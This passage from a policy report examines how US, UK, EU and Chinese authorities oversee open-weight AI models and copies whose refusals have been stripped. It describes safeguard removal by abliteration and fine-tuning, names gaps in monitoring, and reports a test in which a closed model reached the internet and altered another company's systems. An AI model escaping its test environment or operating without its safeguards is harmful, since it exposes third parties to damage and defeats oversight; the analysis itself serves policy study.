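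Fortune reported that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. A company could therefore honestly conclude that its model didn't qualify while officials thought it did.

The reports differ on whether the exemption for open-weight models could end. Dahlkamp and colleagues mentioned no condition or expiry date. But Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, an article in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, wrote that officials at the 4 August meeting told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports, that an exempt open-weight model might face review later if it achieved a breakthrough in capability.

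These accounts could all be true if officials exempted open models for now, kept the option of including them, and saw a large jump in capability as the likely reason to do so. According to Axios, the framework also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Officials could still ask for an early look at a future open-weight model, but the framework would not give them a way to act against Kimi K3 or any other model that people have already downloaded.

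By 10 September the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare on 13 October, still listed the models the framework covers as unknown to the public. The exemption is well reported but won't be official until the text appears.

Officials have been more open about their reasons for sparing open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, The Straits Times reported. He said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of its completion. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the national-security technology strategy the White House published in August does not mention open weights.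 The White House's science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI. The strategy's omission of open weights is weak evidence either way, because its lists are explicitly incomplete.

### The effect of leaving open models out

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses Meta to illustrate the exemption for open-weight models. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the framework as reported, that decision alone would exempt the new model from government review, although the public would have more access to it and Meta would have less control over it.

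A review of an open-weight model could show officials what anyone who alters the model could do with it, by measuring its capabilities once its refusals are gone. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing it. Such a test would answer the common objection that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because criminals will use a copy without them. MacCarthy's reply to that objection, that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, is true but weaker, because the developer of a closed model can notice the attempt and cut off the customer.

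A voluntary review is less effective with Chinese developers. The framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", and China "doesn't care about that", a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Officials are negotiating any limits on Chinese models separately. Even a framework that included open weights would therefore probably have covered Meta before Moonshot AI, and CAISI would still have had to test Moonshot's models after release.

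The government can also act outside the framework to pressure developers. The Congressional Research Service says that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. An open-weight developer could not fully comply with such a demand, because anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

### Homeland-security work

Some officials look directly at models whose safeguards have been removed, mainly because they worry about terrorism. On 22 April 2026, NCITE, a research consortium that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supports, organised a closed demonstration of these models for members of the House of Representatives, according to *The DHS Introduces House Members to Jailbroken AI* (2026) in the newsletter Control Plane.

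Representative Gabe Evans said that models without safeguards answered when asked how to make a nuclear bomb. Andrew Garbarino asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Andy Ogles was struck by how easy most of the tools were to obtain. The session gave lawmakers good evidence that these models exist and will answer almost any question, but it could not show whether the answers would work. Control Plane points out that finding and assembling the materials for a bomb is much harder than getting instructions.

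The newsletter quoted a commentator who called the session a prelude and predicted a push by the summer to regulate open models. According to The Straits Times, some officials considered restrictions, but technology companies objected, and in August the White House told industry that open models were exempt from the review. The demonstration may have influenced individual members, but it didn't prevent the exemption.

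Two proposals in Congress would produce more regular information. The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, sponsored by Representative August Pfluger, would require DHS to produce an annual assessment of terrorist threats involving generative AI. The House Committee on Homeland Security approved it in autumn 2025, and in April 2026 Control Plane reported that as the bill's latest step. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

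An annual assessment would be closer to NTIA's plan than anything else DHS does in public, because it would let Congress compare one year with the next. DHS would need to record which model each person used and whether anyone had removed its safeguards. A count of all extremists who used chatbots would reveal little about altered models, because most of the known cases involve ordinary ones.

In March 2026 Pfluger also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to assess how extremists could use generative AI and AI agents. GAO reviews often take around a year, so this one may not be finished until 2027. GAO can recommend that agencies monitor altered models, but it can't order them to, and it doesn't monitor the models itself.

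*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so Pfluger, a Republican, will be in the minority from January. Democratic leaders have not decided whether to create a special committee on AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, they plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and advise Congress. The caucus is informal, so it can't compel anyone to hand over evidence.

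Democrats are also reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents. Incident reports could supply some of the evidence that NTIA wanted. But developers can report only the incidents they learn about, so the reports would miss most misuse of altered copies on home computers.

### Britain and the European Union

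UK AISI does much the same work as CAISI. It has no legal power to make developers hand over their models, so it relies on voluntary arrangements with developers of closed models and downloads open-weight models once they are public. It also publishes measurements of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking, which are the closest match to NTIA's runway that any of these governments publishes.

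UK AISI's published hacking tests use the official versions of models rather than versions with safeguards removed. This may make little difference for now, since official versions such as Kimi K3 already help with hacking. The same approach would underestimate the risk from a model whose official version reliably refused to help.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever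 is higher.

The EU's AI Act exempts providers from some documentation requirements if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and key technical information public. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. On paper, the EU therefore supervises the most capable open-weight models, which the American review reportedly leaves out.

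If the EU's AI Office found that a large open-weight model gave dangerous help with biology once someone removed its refusals, it could ask how the developer had tested for this and order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market. The order would not remove copies that redistributors had already made, and most people who hold those copies are not "providers" under the AI Act. Someone who alters a model becomes a provider only if the change is large, and removing refusals through abliteration uses far too little computing power to meet the Commission's guideline for a large change.

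The AI Office's power to compel answers is most useful before a release, when it can ask a developer what will happen after someone removes the safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI can't compel developers to answer that question, but they can download the model after release, remove the safeguards and test it.

### Who watches what

CAISI and UK AISI have both tested GLM-5.2, so they know roughly what an abliterated copy on Hugging Face could do. NCITE might count the copy if its name includes "abliterated". The AI Office might question Z.AI about the original if the model falls under its rules. But none of these bodies has a duty to find the copy, test it or tell the others that it exists.

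| Who watches | What they watch | Under what authority | Are modified copies covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Capabilities and security of closed models, and of open-weight models after release | Voluntary agreements for closed models; none needed for public weights | Not routinely |
| NSA and other US agencies | Hacking abilities of advanced models before release; closed models only, according to press reports | Executive Order 14409 and a voluntary, unpublished framework | No, according to press reports |
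| NCITE | Altered models and their possible use by terrorists | Research with DHS support; no power to compel anyone | Yes |
| DHS | Terrorist threats involving generative AI, every year | The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, if it becomes law | Possibly, depending on how DHS does the work |
| GAO | How extremists could use generative AI and AI agents | A request from Representative Pfluger in March 2026 | Possibly |
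| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Causes of AI failures and security breaches | None; an informal group of members | Only if an incident involves one |
| UK AISI | Capabilities of closed and open-weight models, including the lag in hacking | Voluntary access for closed models; none needed for public weights | Not routinely |
| EU AI Office | Whether providers of general-purpose models obey the AI Act | The AI Act, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Only if the change is large enough to make the modifier a provider |

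## Export controls, sanctions and the law of published weights

The US government's review of advanced AI models is voluntary, but its export controls are binding and allow the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. In June 2026 the department used them against two of Anthropic's closed models, and the company switched both off worldwide the same day. But the controls do not cover technology that is already public, including the open-weight models that people download, alter and share.

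### What counts as an export

Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to most technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, so sending a file abroad counts. Giving a foreigner inside the country technology or source code (the form of a program that people write and read) also counts and is called a deemed export, but giving them object code (the form that machines run) does not.

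An item subject to the EAR needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one, usually because of what the item is, where it is going or who will receive it.

The EAR do not cover published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the model, so it easily meets this test. Some developers' licences forbid harmful uses, but those terms probably make no difference, because the regulation concerns limits on sharing an item, not on using it.

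The exemption has an odd effect on altered copies. Someone who abliterates a public model creates new, unpublished weights. Emailing them to one friend abroad is an export, but uploading them to Hugging Face publishes them, so they are no longer subject to the EAR.

| What someone does | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|
| A company sends unpublished weights to a data centre abroad | An export; needs a licence if a control covers the weights |
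| A company gives unpublished weights to a foreign employee in the US | A deemed export if the weights count as technology or source code |
| A developer posts weights for anyone to download and share | Published, so outside the EAR |
| A redistributor posts a compressed copy of a public model | Published, so outside the EAR |
| A hobbyist alters a public model and emails it to one person abroad | An export; needs a licence only if a control covers the weights |
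| A person abroad sends prompts to a closed model on a US server | Disputed, because no weights leave the country |

### The January 2025 rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department added the weights of some AI models to its control list. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a company to get a licence before sending a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and officials would normally refuse one. Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries and territories could receive weights in most of the world without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule also covered closed models that developers trained abroad on controlled American chips. It added no restrictions on using a model through its developer's servers.

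BIS justified this control partly by arguing that anyone with a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards, and that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model could keep its full capabilities permanently. Both points apply at least as well to weights that a developer publishes.

The department exempted open-weight models anyway. It knew of none trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and it judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed models. It also valued their uses, such as independent safety research and translation tools built by small companies. It concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and cited NTIA's 2024 report on the need to keep monitoring.

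The exemption also covered open-weight models that had been fine-tuned with relatively little extra computation, so an uncensored version of Llama made this way could be exported as freely as the original. A closed model from abroad remained controlled even after someone fine-tuned or compressed it.

An open release could loosen the control on closed models. *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the rule did not cover any model trained with less computation than the most advanced published one. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer need a licence. Restricting the closed model's weights would achieve little when anyone could download something at least comparable.

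One of the department's reasons still seemed to hold for Chinese models in October 2026. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Even without the exemption, the rule would not have covered Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. The argument that open models are much less powerful is weaker now that they trail closed ones by months.

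The department never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the department, by then under President Trump, announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from May, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. GAO also found that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected the decision to change little in practice, since GAO cannot make the department enforce anything.

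The regulations still contained the control on weights in mid-August 2026. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that the department could start enforcing it without notice. It also reports that the department sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February, withdrew it in March and planned to issue a new rule by the end of September. If enforced, the old rule would still exempt open weights.

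### Licensing a public release

The Commerce Department has already treated model weights as something it can control, and it has limited the exemption for published material before. Some encryption software and certain files for making guns remain subject to the EAR after publication. The department could try to add the weights of dangerous models to these exceptions.

An export control would have to apply before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Export licensing is poorly suited to this, since officials normally ask where an item is going and who will receive it. Anyone anywhere could download weights posted on Hugging Face, so approving a licence would amount to giving the developer permission to publish.

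The government could instead make developers check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* objects that this would destroy open access. It also argues that people could evade the controls through theft or intermediaries, as they already do with chip controls, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

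Export controls do not cover domestic misuse, which is a large gap for altered models. A person in Ohio who downloads an uncensored model from a server in Virginia has exported nothing. Requiring a licence only for altered copies would not help much abroad either, because anyone there could download the official model and use Heretic to remove its safeguards.

### Encryption, gun files and free speech

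A rule that required permission to publish weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that bar publication until officials approve it. The question of whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers computer code arose in the 1990s, when the government required licences to put encryption software online.

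The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel held that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to one another. They limited their holding to source code. Their opinion is not binding precedent because the full court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the court could rule again.

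Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it held that courts should also consider what the code can do, and that national security can sometimes justify restrictions. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules on encryption were justified.

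Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, treats the encryption disputes as having settled that the government can control intangible code. That is a fair reading for private transfers, but Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their code, and the courts never finally decided when the government may prevent publication. The EAR, published by BIS, still reflect the dispute, since they do not control a printed book of encryption source code but do control the same code in electronic form unless it meets further conditions.

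In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down files that a 3D printer could use directly to make a pistol. The group sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restrictions while the case continued, partly because files posted in the meantime would stay online essentially forever, even if the group eventually lost. The judges did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

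In 2020 the government issued rules to move control of such files to the Commerce Department, but a court challenge delayed the transfer until 2021. The department's regulations, published in the eCFR, exempt published material from control, with a narrow exception for files posted online that are ready for a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun, or a gun's frame or receiver.

Weights resemble those gun files in that a computer can use them immediately and nobody reads them as text. Unlike Bernstein's program, they come from training rather than from a person writing to explain an idea. A government lawyer could therefore argue that weights are closer to a machine part than to a scientific paper.

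A developer could reply that researchers do learn from weights, and that studying them revealed the internal pattern behind refusals. A model also produces text rather than a weapon, and most of that text is harmless. The government can't describe a model by a single purpose, as it can a pistol file, because the model also drafts letters and translates medical records.

A ban on publishing all capable models would therefore be much harder to defend than the exception for gun files. A rule limited to models that officials had shown to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons would be easier to defend, especially if a court again gave weight to the fact that an online release is permanent. Even then, the government would have to explain why less restrictive measures, such as controls on dangerous materials, were not enough.

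### Developers outside the United States

Even if an American rule survived in court, it would have little effect on Chinese developers. The Commerce Department could claim authority over a Chinese open-weight model because its developer had used controlled American chips, as the January 2025 rule did for closed models. But Moonshot AI can publish without the department's cooperation, and by the time officials had established which chips the company used, people in many countries would have the weights.

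Congress could restrict imports of AI models as well as exports. Just Security describes a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would ban importing AI models from China and exporting them to China, including open models. Such a ban could stop American companies from openly using or hosting Qwen, but it would not stop a producer in Germany from abliterating Qwen and posting the result under a new name. Some uploaders don't name the parent model, so American users might not know that such a model was based on a Chinese one.

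### The order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department had far more success restricting access to closed models. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department told the company it needed a licence to make either model available to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

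According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the order came after an Amazon researcher reported a jailbreak that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive had passed the information to officials. Anthropic disputed the jailbreak's importance and, as Hoefer notes, argued that other models already on the market would do the same things.

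The department did not need a new regulation. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export requires a licence. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally not applied its controls on new technologies to foreigners inside the United States, because of the effect on American business. The letter to Anthropic did apply to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that people born abroad make up as much as 70% of technical staff at leading AI companies, so such a ban can lock a company's own engineers out of its models. (The figure may include people who have since become US citizens, to whom the ban would not apply.)

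On 26 June the department allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. When the National Law Review described the episode later in July, Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions.

It is unclear what Anthropic was supposed to have exported. Its weights stayed on its servers, and its customers received only answers, a kind of access the January 2025 rule had deliberately left unrestricted. Hoefer asks whether the export was the weights, the act of answering a prompt or the capability itself. The uncertainty didn't delay the shutdown, because Anthropic complied before any court had considered the question.

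If the department sent Meta a similar letter about Llama 3.3, Meta could do little more than take down its official download page. Meta would also have a strong legal objection, because the weights are already published.

The Anthropic order may also have made open-weight models more attractive. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that users anywhere could download it. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence, although Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order. They also report that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, and that in 2026 they made up about 61% of usage among its top models. They published those figures less than three weeks after the order, so most of the growth probably had other causes. If such orders move customers to downloadable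 models, more people will use models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

### Where export controls still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, where a government can stop many users by acting on a few companies. Anthropic's servers were one such chokepoint. For open-weight models, the most plausible chokepoints are weights not yet released, the advanced chips needed to train and run large models, and the companies that offer access to them.

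Controls on unreleased weights give the government the most options, because officials can still refuse a transfer. They help against theft and private sales of a closed model, but they don't stop a developer from publishing the weights unless the government also changes the publication exemption.

The United States can attach conditions to chip exports before anyone trains a model on the chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The National Law Review reports that cloud companies receiving the chips must promise not to transfer weights trained on them. The department could respond to a breach only if it discovered one, and it could not retrieve weights that someone had already posted. But the threat of losing future chips gives a company a reason to keep its promise.

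Chip controls also affect who can run the largest models, because a company needs a lot of advanced hardware to serve an altered version of Kimi K3 to many customers. Running an abliterated model that fits on a laptop does not require advanced hardware.

Officials could also send a letter like the one sent to Anthropic to an American inference provider that sells an altered model to foreigners. The publication exemption might not protect a provider that made the altered version itself and never released it. But the provider's customers could switch to a foreign provider or download a similar model, which Anthropic's customers could not do with Fable. The letter would remove a convenient service and might push some users towards copies that nobody monitors.

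### Threatened sanctions on Chinese developers

Most American proposals about Chinese open-weight models are not meant to control altered copies. In July 2026, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale, covert distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies. By November, the administration had still not taken punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

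The Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans may not send controlled items without a licence. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American chips and software, but would not by itself stop Americans from downloading Kimi. Treasury sanctions can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. The main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not let the president block imports of "informational materials", so a court might have to decide whether weights qualify.

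These threats are mainly about protecting intellectual property. According to Tech Policy Press, officials were considering the restrictions as retaliation for alleged distillation. If Moonshot stopped copying American models but kept publishing equally capable weights, the threats would have worked, even though producers of altered models would have just as much to alter.

Sanctions could indirectly reduce the supply of de-restricted copies. A developer with fewer chips might release weaker models, or release them later, which would give defenders more time. Ending distillation could have a similar, though perhaps small, effect. Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubts that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, even though OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Uren also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks the effect of distillation is overstated and becoming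 less important.

Sanctions might also force Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Moonshot's official pages. It is less clear whether Hugging Face would have to remove the copies of Kimi in other people's accounts, because Moonshot neither owns those accounts nor earns anything from them. A separate proposal would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations wrote to the government warning against broad restrictions on open models.

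### Disclosure and the House investigation

In November 2026, Reuters reported a milder proposal. The Treasury and the White House's science office had discussed requiring American companies that use Chinese AI models to say so on their websites. Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to disclose this. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

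Disclosure would show which companies depend on Chinese developers but reveal almost nothing about models with their safeguards removed, because a customer-service agent built on the official Qwen and one built on an abliterated copy would both count as Chinese AI. People who publish uncensored models already advertise them, and criminals would not disclose their use. The government could ask companies to disclose whether they use a model with its safeguards removed, whatever its country of origin, but Reuters did not report that the plan includes this.

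A congressional investigation has the same focus. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, began examining American companies' use of Chinese AI in 2026. They wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and Anysphere built Composer 2, a model in its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi. Garbarino had seen what models without safeguards will answer at the April demonstration for House members. But the letters went to companies that use Chinese models for ordinary business, not to the producers and redistributors of altered copies.

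The three most used models on OpenRouter in October 2026 were Chinese, according to The Straits Times, and a US government website had used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations. A campaign to embarrass companies that use them might reduce dependence on Chinese models, but it would affect the supply of altered models only if Chinese developers lost so much business that they published less.

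### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has proposed controls that could do more to limit the supply. In July 2026, Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) about limits on sending weights and training data abroad. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that 23 of them relate to AI and that the public could comment until 15 November.

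Under the draft, a Chinese company would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model if its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that met the training threshold, but four that met the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. The ranking test is vague because it doesn't specify a ranking body, and a model could qualify on one measure alone, such as safety or training efficiency. The draft also covers the core technology of models trained on important Chinese data, according to Shivam.

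It is unclear how the draft would treat a public release. The ministries also introduced a temporary duty to register exports of these technologies, effective immediately. It applies when a company sells or licenses a technology abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and the commerce ministry can add other cases. Publicly posted weights have no named buyer, but the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

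If public releases do need licences, China would have the power to stop a model before anyone could download it. The United States has so far declined to claim that power for open weights. China also would not face a First Amendment challenge. An official who refused a licence for a successor to Kimi K3 would deny producers everywhere the weights they need to make an altered version. Licensing is the only one of these measures that could directly cut the supply of new models to alter.

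Reducing misuse abroad does not seem to be the main aim of the proposed controls. ChinaTalk groups them into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security. The commerce ministry described the controls as limited, and foreigners could still use the most capable models through Chinese companies' own apps and servers. The companies would keep their customers without releasing the weights and, as a side effect, would gain the logs and account controls that open releases lack. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the draft as a demonstration that China can cut off the supply, not a decision to do so.

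The parameter limit would mostly affect models too large to run at home. A developer could stay under it with a model of 1.9 trillion parameters. Officials could still require a licence for that model, or for one small enough to run on a laptop, under the ranking test or the provision on Chinese data. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. It therefore excludes every Qwen model now on Hugging Face, and most altered copies of Chinese models come from Qwen.

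## Duties on modifiers, repositories and hosting services

China's draft export controls would not apply to the Qwen models already public, or to the altered copies people have made of them. A government that wants to act on those copies has to deal with whoever makes, stores, runs or uses them. A law could place duties on any of the six parties in the table below, but the two easiest to find, the original developer and the repository, did not remove the refusals.

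| Who | Main existing duty | A possible further duty | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | In the EU, a copyright policy and a training summary; for the most capable models, also testing and reducing risks | Show before release what the model does once someone strips its refusals | Cannot correct or recall copies |
| Producer | Criminal law on tools made for crime; EU provider duties only after very heavy retraining | Retest the model after altering it and publish the result | More than a thousand producers, many using pseudonyms |
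| Redistributor | The terms of the original licence | Stop repackaging models that advertise removed safeguards | Anyone else can compress the same model |
| Repository | Remove illegal files once it knows about them | Ban models whose safeguards someone has removed | Unlabelled files and legitimate uses |
| Inference provider | In the EU, make chatbots identify themselves as machines | Check customers, keep records and filter the most dangerous answers | Customers can move abroad or offline |
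| User | Criminal law on what they do with the answers | An offence of possessing tools built for a specific crime | Offline use is hard to detect |

### What the original developer owes

A regulator can usually find the original developer and fine it, but EU law leaves unclear what duties a developer has once someone else has altered its model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that neither the AI Act nor the European Commission's guidelines assign responsibility for a change too small to create a new model. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible.

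Orrick was mainly concerned with documentation, which goes out of date when someone retrains a model on new data. If a court applied the same reading to safeguards, Meta would be responsible for altered copies of Llama that it can't see, correct or recall.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the code acknowledges that misuse of an open-weight model is hard to monitor, so it encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. Mistral has reportedly committed to the code. Developers that don't follow it may get more questions from the AI Office, including about changes to a model throughout its life. An open-weight developer could describe its own changes, but it usually wouldn't know who else has altered the model.

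### The EU's one-third threshold

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, so the European Commission set out its view in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

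A worked example shows how far safeguard removal falls below this. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token (word fragment) of text: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A developer that trains a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about

6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations.

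A third of that is 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Suppose a producer fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of examples in which it complies with every request. The fine-tuning takes about

6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (10 × 10<sup>6</sup>) = 4.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> calculations,

which is 500,000 times less than the threshold. To cross it, the producer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. Abliteration edits the weights without retraining the model, so it may not involve any training computation in the guidelines' sense.

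A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, still about 70,000 times what the fine-tuning in the example used. For a model that poses systemic risk, it is a third of 10<sup>25</sup>.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper that opposes broad restrictions on open models, likewise argues that the most dangerous modifications need too little computation to reach any such threshold. The Commission's reasoning supports a duty on people who retrain a model heavily, because doing so probably changes it a great deal. But a small change can also have a large effect, as when Llama 3.1 8B's safety score fell from 97 to about 3.

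The guidelines leave some room to argue that a producer of altered models is a provider anyway, because the computing threshold is only an indicator and removing the refusals from a very capable model could significantly change its systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", namely when they cross the one-third threshold. A producer could cite that answer in its defence. Neither document binds the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

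Lowering the threshold would have a limited effect because a modifier's duties cover only the modification. For an ordinary model, they consist mostly of documenting the change and the new training data, and some of these duties no longer apply if the modifier releases the result under an open-source licence. A modifier could comply fully and still publish a model that answers every question about poisons. Thousands of people who adapt models for medicine or translation would have to do the same paperwork. The Act might also not apply to hobbyists at all, because it defines supplying a model on the market as a commercial activity, whether or not the supplier charges.

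Provider duties would matter more for altered copies of models that pose systemic risk. Anyone who produced such a copy would have to notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them, which would be very hard to reconcile with deliberately removing the safeguards. The Commission could add a test based on purpose, making anyone who commercially publishes such a model after removing its safeguards a provider, however much computing power they used. This would reach these producers without burdening everyone else. The Commission has said its approach may change as technology and the market develop.

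The Commission had not changed the threshold by late August 2026, when artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* still gave it as one third. The Commission's own page says the guidelines were published on 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, gives two different dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but the rules it describes match those of 2025.

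The AI Office has also published answers to questions from industry. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, according to these answers, duties may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control of the resulting system. Control could matter for an inference provider that alters a model and runs it on its own servers. CADE also reports that the office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. This approach is better suited to an established company such as Mistral than to an anonymous account with a single upload.

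A separate rule covers AI systems, which are finished products built around a model. Someone who modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its provider, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). High-risk uses include recruitment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An uncensored chatbot for general conversation would probably not count as high-risk. Most of the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 or later.

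### What deleting accounts achieves

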